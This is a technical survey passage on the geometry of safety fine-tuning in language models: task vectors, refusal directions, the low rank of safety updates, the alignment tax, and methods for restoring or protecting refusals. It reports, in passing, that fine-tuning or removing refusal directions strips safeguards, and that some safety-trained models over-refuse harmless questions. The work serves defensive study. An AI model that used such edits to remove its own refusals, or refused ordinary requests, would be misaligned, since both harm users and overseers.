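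*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that disentanglement in a linearised model requires one task's vector to be orthogonal to the gradients on the other task's inputs, which means that the vector's Fisher length on those inputs is zero. The paper proves that this follows if the two tasks use separate internal features, but points out that tasks in practice often share them. It therefore adds a fine-tuning penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update towards being orthogonal to one another. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) instead penalises interference using a stored curvature matrix, so it doesn't need the other tasks' data.

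Safety is a hard case for disentanglement because a harmful medical question falls in the input domain of both a safety vector and a medical vector. The two vectors can't be disentangled on that question unless one of them has no effect on it.

### The kernel view

If gradients stay almost constant during fine-tuning, we can trace the implicit reward back to individual training examples. Each gradient step adds a multiple of one example's gradient to the task vector, so τ · g(y) is a weighted sum of similarities between y and the training examples. The similarity between two examples is the dot product of their gradients, called the neural tangent kernel. A refusal to a new prompt gains probability to the extent that its gradient resembles those of the training refusals.

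*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, uses the one-step version of this formula to measure how training on one prompt changes the response to another. It applies the formula only to the first token, because whole responses are more complicated.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the kernel description on 14 language tasks. It often fitted when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, as in pre-training, but the prompt had to be meaningful. These tasks were small classification problems, where fine-tuning has little to change. Safety training makes a larger change when it moves most of the probability from compliance to refusal.

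*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that in larger language models, fine-tuning changes the kernel's size but hardly changes its direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99. This suggests that the direction of a tilt is more predictable than its strength. However, a few large entries can dominate this similarity, so rare responses may still behave differently.

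A penalty for moving away from the original weights makes the kernel description only somewhat more accurate. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned and linearised versions of RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model. When it classified film reviews as positive or negative, the KL divergence between the two versions was 0.54 nats without the penalty and 0.32 with the strongest penalty, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. For scale, a prediction made with 100% confidence has a divergence of 0.54 nats from the same prediction made with 58% confidence.

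Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, measured the error in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They moved one layer's weights along the gradient of a chosen token's logit and compared the predicted change with the actual one over 100 factual prompts. The slope of actual on predicted change was 0.99 for a step of length 0.001, 0.89 for 0.01, and 0.21 for 0.1, where the prediction explained only 19% of the variation. Fine-tuning moved the parameters by 0.28 to 2.5 in the RoBERTa experiments, but these lengths aren't directly comparable with the step lengths because a task vector spreads over many layers and mostly follows less steep directions.

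A first-order prediction can be accurate even when the tilt it describes is unwanted. Chang and colleagues also compared the gradients for a fact and its negation, such as those for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and after "The capital of France is not". In the last layers of the Qwen model, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.85, so a small update that makes the answer more likely where it is true will typically also make it more likely where it is false.

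### Averaging weights and averaging logits

The comparison between averaging weights and averaging logits goes back to *Model soups* (2022). *Rewarded soups* (2023) then used a Taylor expansion to show that the two methods nearly agree when the fine-tuned models are close together.

*BUMP* (2026) found that mixing the weights of two small image classifiers brought their predictions only modestly closer, in KL divergence, to the average of their logits, leaving a substantial gap. This is a reason for caution with models that lie far apart, but two language models fine-tuned from the same weights may be much closer together.

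### Safety vectors in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning on harmless specialist data can remove a model's refusals, so several teams try to restore safety afterwards. *LSSF* adds only the low-rank part of a safety vector to the fine-tuned model, on the grounds that the rest impairs performance on general tasks. *EnchTable* (2025) gets its vector by fine-tuning on harmful data in the tangent space, where vectors interfere less, and then scales the vector to limit interference with the specialist model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the original model's refusal direction, an activation direction linked to refusing, into the fine-tuned weights.

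*You Snooze, You Lose* provides an unusually detailed comparison of such repairs. It trained LoRA adapters for eight professional fields on seven base models, each in two versions, with and without safety data. Its own method, NeWTral, is a network that learns from these pairs to predict the safe adapter from the unsafe one. Three earlier methods, Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA, project, prune or weaken an adapter using one fixed reference for safety. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer, and how closely answers to harmless questions matched the unsafe specialist's:

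| Method | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Knowledge retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data included in training | 71.4 | 2.0 | 88.2 |
| KL penalty towards the base model | 71.4 | 71.2 | 89.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 71.4 | 53.7 | 65.6 |
| SPLoRA | 54.1 | 46.8 | 73.2 |
| CSULoRA | 54.1 | 43.6 | 68.0 |
| NeWTral | 71.4 | 10.5 | 87.4 |

The KL penalty made almost no difference because the base model had no refusal behaviour to preserve. NeWTral also lowered factual accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, close to the 2.8-point drop from training with safety data.

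The paper attributes the weakness of the fixed methods to the angles between safety displacements (safe adapter minus unsafe adapter). On Qwen2.5-7B, displacements from different fields had an average cosine of only 0.028, and the paper concludes that no single direction can repair every adapter. The measurement doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The two adapters for the same field had a cosine of only 0.207 with each other, although they were trained on the same specialist data, so much of each displacement may be variation between training runs. If every displacement consisted of one shared safety component plus unrelated noise, a cosine of 0.028 would still be consistent with a shared component about a sixth as long as the displacement.

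A weight change can make a model safer even when only a small component of it points toward the safe version. One of NeWTral's two networks moved adapters by about 0.23 times the distance to the safe version, but at a cosine of 0.10 to that direction, so it covered only about 2% of the straight line. On Llama-3.1-8B, it still cut unsafe answers from 67% to 19%. The length and angle of a weight change are poor guides to how it tilts the distribution, because the tilt depends on the product of the change with the gradients.

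NeWTral uses a nonlinear network to choose a weight correction for each adapter, but its success doesn't show that the output responds nonlinearly to the weights either. A more direct test of whether adding a vector tilts the distribution would be to add a fixed safety vector, chosen for its effect on log-probabilities, at a tuned scale.

NeWTral's final step offers some indirect support for the geometric mixture. It interpolates between the weights proposed by a cautious network and an aggressive one, with a different coefficient for each weight matrix. On four of the seven models, the result gave fewer unsafe answers than either network alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 7% of answers were unsafe, compared with 19% and 24% for the two networks alone. A geometric mixture can reduce unsafe answers in this way when the two models fail on different prompts, because it makes an answer rare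 if either model rarely gives it. The varying coefficients could also explain the improvement, and the paper favours that explanation.

### Which operations the approximation supports

The tilt is most trustworthy for scaling down a safety vector and for averaging two closely related models, because these operations have the smallest second-order errors. Adding a safety vector to a specialist model is reasonable if the developer tests the result on harmful requests from that speciality, where the two vectors are most likely to interact. Negation and amplification are extrapolations. They may work, as they did for toxic text in GPT-2, but the size of their effect is much harder to predict from a measured log-ratio.

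The largest step in weight space that still acts like a tilt varies between models. Steps of 0.1 were already too long in one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while CLIP's task vectors combined well up to a coefficient of about 1. A developer can estimate the error by testing the vector at half strength. In the example with h = 2, the half-strength vector raises the log-odds of refusal by 1.75, while the tilt predicts 2. If higher-order terms are small, the expected error from negating or doubling the full vector is eight times this gap, or 2. Since the full vector changes the log-odds by 4, negating it would achieve only half the predicted effect.

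## How low-rank are safety edits, and are they separate from capabilities?

A task vector can have billions of entries, yet researchers often describe safety edits as low-rank. The phrase can mean any of three things:

- Safety training produces a weight change that lies mostly in a few directions.
- A weight change in only a few directions is enough to make a model safe.
- Refusals in the finished model depend on a few directions.

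Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. In the earlier example, the weight change had one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. If only the strongest direction affects refusals, a rank-one change would have been enough to produce the same effect on refusals, even though training produced a change of rank 101.

The idea goes back to two results from 2024, which Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) summarise in *LoX*. Wei and colleagues identified low-rank parts of the weights that safety depended on but general usefulness did not. Arditi and colleagues traced refusals to a single direction in a model's activations, which corresponds to rank-one parts of its weight matrices. Both results concern what refusals depend on in a finished model, and neither gives the rank of the change that safety training made.

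### The rank of unrestricted updates

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* measured how full fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals changed the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. The stable rank of the weight change was about 40 to 100 in most layers. The paper calls this high, and it is far above the rank of one that a single refusal direction would have. But it is also far below the stable rank of a square matrix of pure noise, which is about a quarter of the matrix's width, or roughly 1,000 for a width of 4,096.

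Updates from reinforcement learning can be sparse without having low rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with only 6–15% after SFT. Yet in the four models whose rank they report, the updates averaged at least 99.2% of the maximum rank. Similarly, a large diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank even though most of its entries are zero.

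This result rules out updates that lie entirely in a small subspace, but it doesn't measure how much of the updates' energy is in a few directions. Many of the models had also learned mathematics or general preferences, so the result isn't specific to safety.

### Six directions with a small share of the energy

Perin and colleagues tested how much of an alignment update a model needs in order to refuse. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on up to 65,600 human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then kept only the strongest few directions of the change in each weight matrix. The model trained on the most data needed six directions per matrix to refuse as reliably as it did with the full update. Another Llama model, trained on 22,500 examples, and two versions of Mistral-7B needed three.

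These few directions hold only a small part of the update. For the model that needed six, the averages over all weight matrices were:

| Directions kept | Share of the update's length | Approximate share of its energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 93% |

So six directions restored the refusals, although they held only about 15% of the energy. However, all 100 test requests were plainly harmful, so a model that refused everything would have passed. Finer behaviour, such as giving a safe partial answer, may need more directions.

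LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, strengthens these top directions to protect a model against later training:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α Projₖ(ΔW)

Here ΔW is the alignment update and Projₖ(ΔW) is the part in its k strongest directions. With k = 6 and α = 1.25, these directions end up at 2.25 times their trained strength. Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on several datasets and measured the percentage of harmful requests that it answered:

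| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11 | 0 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32 | 9 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52 | 7 |
| Harmful examples | 63 | 9 |
| Examples of an obedient persona | 84 | 42 |

The last figure is unreliable because its three runs gave 12%, 38% and 77%. On the Llama model aligned with less data, the result for the obedient persona was worse with LoX (81%) than without it (69%). LoX also lowered the main model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale before any later training, and shortened some refusals to a bare "No". Strengthening the whole update by the same factor lowered helpfulness to 1.53 and produced broken text, so amplifying the weaker directions did more harm than good.

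Perin and colleagues conclude that later training erodes safety by counteracting the top directions, citing a fall in the top ten directions' share of the total weight change from 0.39 to 0.22 after training on mathematics. But the total includes changes from the new training, so the share would fall even if that training left the top directions alone. A 78% increase in the length of the total weight change would be enough to produce the reported drop. The success of LoX is better evidence that these directions matter.

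### Training with a low-rank update

*LoRA is All You Need* compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both methods made the models about equally safe, but LoRA preserved much more of their ability in mathematics, science and programming. On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank-1 LoRA gave the best or nearly the best trade-off between safety and these abilities.

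Rank 1 here means one direction per weight matrix. The model has 48 layers, and the standard setup changed three matrices in each, for a total of 144 rank-1 changes. A smaller edit, which still used 16 directions, changed one matrix in each of 16 middle layers. It worked about as well on mathematics and science and slightly less well on programming.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, ran a similar comparison on chat models, using SFT on 4,000 adversarial requests paired with safe responses. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, and the scores on tests of knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (MATH-500):

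| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | Full | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | Full | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

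Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless questions, so part of the apparent loss of knowledge came from the models refusing questions they could still have answered. Full fine-tuning also made the models safer than the other method did, so the comparison is fairest for Llama, where the two methods reached nearly the same safety.

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to its updates being nearly orthogonal to the original weights. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the original weights with the eight strongest of the update and took the largest cosine between any pair. Among the most similar matrices, this cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

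A low value here is weak evidence that the update is separate from capabilities, because a random update would also give a low value. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016, and the largest of 64 such cosines is about 0.04. The test also leaves out thousands of weaker input directions, which may be necessary for general tasks.

The activations provide better evidence. In most layers LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, yet it changed the activations less on ordinary instructions and more on adversarial requests. LoRA adapters trained on finance or programming impaired general performance more than the safety adapter did, so its small side effects aren't due to LoRA alone.

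The two papers disagree about the details. Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks tended to impair general performance more, whereas *LoRA is All You Need* recommends rank 1. The latter also offers a theory, derived for linear regression, in which the damage to an old task is at most proportional to

(LoRA rank − rank the new task needs) / stable rank of the old task

By this account, LoRA protects complex abilities such as reasoning better than simple ones. Consistent with this, LoRA lost its advantage on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model tested on simpler language tasks. But the open-ended conversation score of Mou and colleagues' Qwen model barely changed, from 7.65 to 7.64. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's small size may therefore explain the failure better than the kind of ability tested. The theory also assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular inputs, so it can't show whether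 safety and capability are separate.

### How many refusal directions are there?

A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activation on requests it should decline and its average activation on harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed such directions for 11 kinds of request. Some were harmful, while others lacked necessary information or asked for something the model couldn't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Those for safety and content policy formed one cluster, and those for missing information or abilities formed another. Most were computed with the same harmless prompts, which tends to raise the cosines, so the underlying differences may be larger.

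Adding any of the 11 directions to the activations nevertheless made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. The cosines between the directions help explain why their effects were similar. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding one also moves the activation half as far along the other, so adding more of it can make up for the difference in angle.

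Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30–50% of the requests that lacked information or exceeded its abilities. These refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even safety refusals don't have a unique direction. It searched for cones, which are sets of the form

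λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular and every direction in the set strengthens refusal. All the tested models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had such cones with up to five dimensions. A one-dimensional edit can therefore control refusals even though the model represents refusal in several dimensions.

### Do the same directions serve useful learning?

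If safety had a subspace of its own, a developer could protect it during later training without losing anything useful. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the strongest directions of two weight changes. The first was from the base model to the public chat model. The second was from the base model to a version they had trained only on safe answers, so it leaves out the rest of chat training.

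In the first of four experiments, they fine-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each new update that lay in the candidate safety directions. Those directions held no more of the harmful update's energy than of the mathematical one's. But they were unusually effective. Compared with equally many random directions, they preserved more of the gain in mathematics and also more of the increase in harmfulness. The pattern also appeared with a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. On the smallest Qwen model, keeping half of the directions gave:

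| Part of the update kept | Accuracy in mathematics | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Strongest safety directions | 55% | 1.80 |
| Random directions | 52% | 1.68 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

The second experiment removed the candidate directions from the mixed update. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced math accuracy faster, so the filter was worse than a random one.

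In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. The largest overlap was between mathematics and harmful training in the chat models, and between mathematics and safety training in the models trained only on safe answers. The researchers had expected safety training and harmful training to overlap most, since they change the same behaviour in opposite ways.

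The last experiment compared activations. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions of a safety update are ones in which a model learns easily, whatever it is trained on. Their experiments support this well, but they are weaker evidence that no linear safety subspace exists. The smallest subspace they tested had 1% of the directions, or about 40 for a matrix 4,096 wide, while Perin and colleagues needed only three to six directions to restore refusals. A small safety-specific part could go unnoticed among 40 directions. Overlap measures also ignore signs, so two updates can overlap heavily even if they push in opposite ways along the same directions.

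In LoX, strengthening six directions protected refusals but made the model less helpful. We would expect this if those directions also affected ordinary answers.

### Young's geometry of the alignment tax

The loss of capability that comes with safety training is often called the alignment tax. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives its size from angles between directions in a model's activations. The theory has four ingredients:

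1. A safety direction v of length 1, such as a refusal direction.
2. A capability direction c of length 1, in which a small change of the activations improves a test score fastest.
3. A shift δ of the activations, whose length is at most B because of the KL penalty.
4. The resulting changes in safety, S = v · δ, and in capability, C = c · δ.

If α is the angle between v and c, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

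S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space of capability directions. With one capability, τ = cos² α. The most safety that a developer can gain without changing any capability is B√(1 − τ). Some examples:

| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change if the shift follows v | Safety gain with capability held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
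| 0° | 1 | +B | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | B |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5B | 0.87B |
| 180° | 1 | −B | 0 |

When the safety and capability directions are 120° apart, unconstrained safety training loses capability equal to half the budget. Training that holds capability fixed still achieves 87% of the safety gain. So even when safety and capability overlap moderately, training that avoids the shared part can lose very little capability.

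The tax rate in the table is a squared cosine, so it is 1 at both 0° and 180°. Young interprets a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, although at 0° the two rise together. Young does discuss such cases as a "negative tax", but the rate alone doesn't distinguish them from cases where safety and capability conflict, so we can't use it alone to predict whether a test score will fall.

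When many capabilities are involved, Young divides the tax into two parts. The first comes from unrelated capabilities, which overlap with safety only by chance, and m of them in d dimensions add about m/d to the rate. A hundred such capabilities in 4,096 dimensions would add 0.024, and this figure shrinks as models get wider. The second part comes from skills that safety and capabilities share, and it would remain however large the model is. Young's example is persuasive writing, which relies on much the same understanding of readers as manipulation.

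Young also claims that when two safety goals pull a capability in opposite directions, holding the capability fixed improves the trade-off between them. Only the angle between the goals improves, measured after removing each goal's component along the capability. The constraint can't make any new combination of gains possible. For example, if two perpendicular goals have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with the capability, fixing the capability raises the cosine between the goals from 0 to 0.33, but the largest equal gain on both goals stays at 0.71B.

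The theory depends on several assumptions, most of which Young acknowledges:

- Safety and capability correspond to straight directions in the activations.
- The shift is small and similar for all prompts, so the results describe average behaviour rather than adversarial requests.
- The KL penalty limits every direction equally.

The last assumption is doubtful because the outputs of the larger models in *FishBack* were sensitive to only a few activation directions. Young gives a version that first rescales the activations by the Fisher information, but this could change the angles considerably. Young's paper contains no experiments. In it, Young interprets earlier reports of small capability losses as cases of a low tax rate, but concedes that other theories would fit them too.

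### Projecting out the shared part

Two training methods try to avoid the shared part. They estimate which directions matter for general tasks and keep safety training out of them, rather than looking for a subspace that belongs to safety.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, work with gradients. At regular intervals, their method computes the gradient of the loss on a few small datasets for abilities such as reasoning and programming. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these gradients, the safety gradient g becomes

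g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

A small step along g′ leaves the losses on those datasets unchanged to first order. In a pipeline of SFT followed by DPO, the method raised the average gain across safety and general tests from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine safety with other abilities, so they don't isolate how much capability the projection preserved. Sun and colleagues also point out that the alignment tax has causes besides conflicting gradients, such as poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals.

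Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, work with activations. They run 1,000 general examples through the model and collect the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix K. If a weight change Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK

and the matrix treats those inputs exactly as before. If this holds in every layer, the model's outputs on the examples can't change, however large Δ is. Sun and colleagues' condition guarantees this kind of protection only for small steps. In practice, real text uses almost every input direction to some extent. Niu and colleagues therefore allow changes in directions that the examples use very little, so the protection is only approximate.

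They trained two models with GRPO and a reward from a safety classifier, without a KL penalty. Harmful answers are from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the other columns give scores for mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (AlpacaEval):

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before | 7.5% | 75.4 | 96.2 |
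| | After | 0.2% | 76.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before | 13.8% | 81.7 | 94.4 |
| | After | 0.5% | 82.0 | 94.3 |

Instruction following fell by 2.9 points, the largest drop on any of seven general tests. By comparison, ordinary DPO on safety labels cut the Llama model's mathematics score to 62.6. GRPO with neither the projection nor a KL penalty made the models safe but impaired general abilities. Adding the usual KL penalty preserved those abilities but made the models less safe. A KL penalty penalizes every departure from the reference model, including the intended one on harmful requests, whereas the projection mainly limits changes on general text.

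These results are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, whose filter removed the main directions of a safety update from later training. Those directions turned out to be useful for mathematics too. Niu and colleagues instead start from the directions that general tasks use and restrict safety training to the rest. When they increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their general abilities but became less safe, because fewer directions remained for safety training to use.

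## Why would a safety edit have low rank?

Six directions per weight matrix were enough to restore refusals in Llama-2-7B, and rank-1 LoRA was enough to teach refusals to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The rank may be this low because the training examples all call for nearly the same change, because the structure of the model's outputs leaves little room for other changes, or because fine-tuning needs few dimensions whatever it teaches. Only the first explanation implies that the rank should grow as developers teach more kinds of safe behaviour.

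### A one-layer model

Suppose a model has a single weight matrix W and computes its logits as u = Wh, where h lists the features of the prompt. Let p be the model's probabilities, and let e have a 1 for the correct response and 0 elsewhere. With a learning rate of 1, one step of SFT on one example changes the weights by

ΔW = (e − p)hᵀ

This is an outer product, in which each entry is the product of one output error and one input feature. Every row is a multiple of hᵀ, so the update has rank one. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) derives the same form for each layer of a deeper network, where the error is backpropagated through the later layers.

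We can apply this to the three-response example by treating each response as a single token. The reference probabilities are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, so if the correct response is a refusal, the error is (0.80, −0.30, −0.50). Let the prompt features be danger, topic and dual use. A request about weapons has features (2, 1, 0) and one about fraud has (2, −1, 0). Their updates add up to:

| | Danger | Topic | Dual use |
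|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-answers | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Complies | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum would have rank one even if the topics didn't cancel, because both prompts have the same output error. If the errors differed slightly, the sum would still be close to rank one. For example, if the model had started with probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 on the fraud request, the sum would have had singular values of 4.23 and 0.05.

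Now add a dual-use question with features (1, 0, 2), for which the correct response is a half-answer. Its error is (−0.20, 0.70, −0.50), and the sum becomes:

| | Danger | Topic | Dual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 3.0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Half-answers | −0.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Complies | −2.5 | 0 | −1.0 |

This matrix has rank two, with singular values of 3.94 and 1.76, but its stable rank is only 1.2. If the dual-use question had activated only the danger feature, the sum would have stayed at rank one, and the model would have learned a compromise between refusing and half-answering. A new direction therefore requires both a new kind of input and a new output error.

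### From one layer to a transformer

For a batch of text, the gradient of a layer's weights is the matrix product QHᵀ, where H holds the input activations for every token and Q holds the errors. The gradient's rank can't exceed the rank of either matrix. In *AGZO*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and found that, in most layers, ten directions of the input activations contained almost all of the gradient. This task is unrelated to safety, so concentrated inputs are probably common in fine-tuning.

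The output errors on refusals can be even more concentrated. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, analyses the first token of each refusal. If E is a matrix with one row per prompt and a 1 for the correct first token, its stable rank is

1 / (share of the most common first token)

If at least 96% of the training refusals began with "I", as Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals did, E would have a stable rank of at most 1.04. The stable rank would be 10 if the refusals were split equally among ten first tokens.

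Varied refusals can still produce a concentrated update, because the actual errors are the rows of E − P and so also depend on the model's predictions P. Suppose the model has a 0.9 probability of starting its response to any harmful prompt with "Sure" and spreads the rest thinly. Even with ten equally common refusal openings, the stable rank of the errors is about 2, because every example lowers the probability of "Sure".

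These formulas describe single training steps. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) presents a theorem that, in deep networks without nonlinearities, every weight update throughout training stays in the same small subspace if the target is a low-rank matrix. Safety training of a real transformer has no such guarantee. Its errors vary from token to token, and the common optimizer Adam rescales each gradient entry separately, which can raise the rank. This may be why measured updates have a few strong directions and many weak ones.

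### The softmax bottleneck

Low rank could also come from the output layer. The next-token logits form a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per token. It is the product of the final activations and the unembedding vectors, so its rank is at most D, the width of the hidden layer. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that a model therefore can't match a language whose true log-probabilities have a much higher rank.

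Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts one constant per row, which adds at most one to the rank. So the alignment delta in next-token log-probabilities has rank at most D + 1 if the unembedding vectors stay fixed, or 2D + 1 if training changes them. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width D of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the limits are 4,097 and 8,193. Both limits are far too high to explain why six directions, or one, should be enough.

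The bottleneck also filters what a model learns. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) compares the ideal change in logits, which would reduce the loss fastest, with the change that the rest of the network can receive through the output layer. The ideal change has nearly full rank, but on ordinary web text the output layer removes 95–99% of its norm. Godey and Artzi also prove that a hidden layer only two numbers wide can give the most likely next token its correct probability for every prompt, so the bottleneck doesn't force a model to treat all harmful requests alike.

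The width limit applies only to one token at a time, so it puts no useful limit on whole responses. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) illustrate this in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* with a model whose final activation is a single number. That number can depend in any way on a prompt and the beginning of a response together, so a table with one row per prompt and one column per beginning can have any rank.

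### Low rank in longer sequences

In real models, these larger tables are approximately low-rank anyway. Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia and recorded the logits of the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. In OLMo-7B, an open model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.54).

When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank gives the same relative accuracy however many prompts and continuations the table contains. When it is below 0.5, the rank needed eventually grows in proportion to the size of the table. An untrained version of OLMo-1B had an exponent of 0.37, and the low-rank structure appeared early in pre-training, so the structure comes from learning language and not from the architecture alone.

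"Low" is relative here, because the approximation improves slowly as the rank increases. In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same researchers found that the average error in OLMo2-1B fell roughly in proportion to the rank raised to the power of −0.1. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 therefore cut the error by only about 37%.

If the logit tables of a reference model and a safety-trained model can both be approximated by matrices of rank r, their difference can be approximated by a matrix of rank at most 2r. But the approximation errors carry over to the difference and may be larger than a safety change that affects few prompts. Golowich and colleagues measured individual models on ordinary text, including code and mathematics. Their results make a low-rank difference plausible, but they don't show that safety training produces one.

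### Low intrinsic dimension

The idea that fine-tuning needs few dimensions is older than most work on safety training. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix and training changes only the short vector z. With 200 numbers in z, a RoBERTa model reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at recognising paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers. By this account, low dimension is nothing special to safety.

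However, intrinsic dimension isn't the same as rank. If z has one entry, training can move the weights only along one line, but moving along that line adds a multiple of a random matrix to each weight matrix, and a random matrix has full rank. The experiment also shows only that a small subspace is enough to learn a task, not that unrestricted training stays in one.

A better test of whether low rank is special to safety is to compare updates from different kinds of data. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* did this on Qwen2.5-0.5B:

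| Training data | Stable rank, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% |
| Python code | 9.4% |
| Preferences (DPO) | 5.3% |
| Preferences, half of them swapped | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia with shuffled words | 4.2% |
| None (random noise) | 43.6% |

Swapping half of the preferences stopped the model from learning them but left the stable rank almost unchanged. It favoured the preferred answer in 51% of new pairs, compared with 65% after normal DPO. Training on shuffled text, which teaches little beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update, and the paper doesn't explain why. The experiment used general instructions and preferences, not safety data, but it shows that a low stable rank in the weights is poor evidence that training taught only a few behaviours.

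Low rank is also common in activations. Nakamura found that the difference between English and French text, or between questions and statements, needed only 1.9 to 2.7 times as many components as the change from alignment. The alignment change needed few components mostly because all the harmful prompts shared a shift. Subtracting this average shift raised the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variation from 12–17 to 76–80.

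The rank of an update still depends somewhat on the task. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026), training on mathematics problems produced relatively high-rank updates in nearly every layer, while training on translation and a logical inference task did so in only some layers. Refusing may be easier to learn than mathematics, which could help explain why a safety edit would have low rank.

### Rank in weights and rank in log-probabilities

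The rank of a weight update can differ from the rank of the resulting change in log-probabilities. In the one-layer model, training on a prompt with features h changes the logits for another prompt, h′, by

(e − p)(h · h′)

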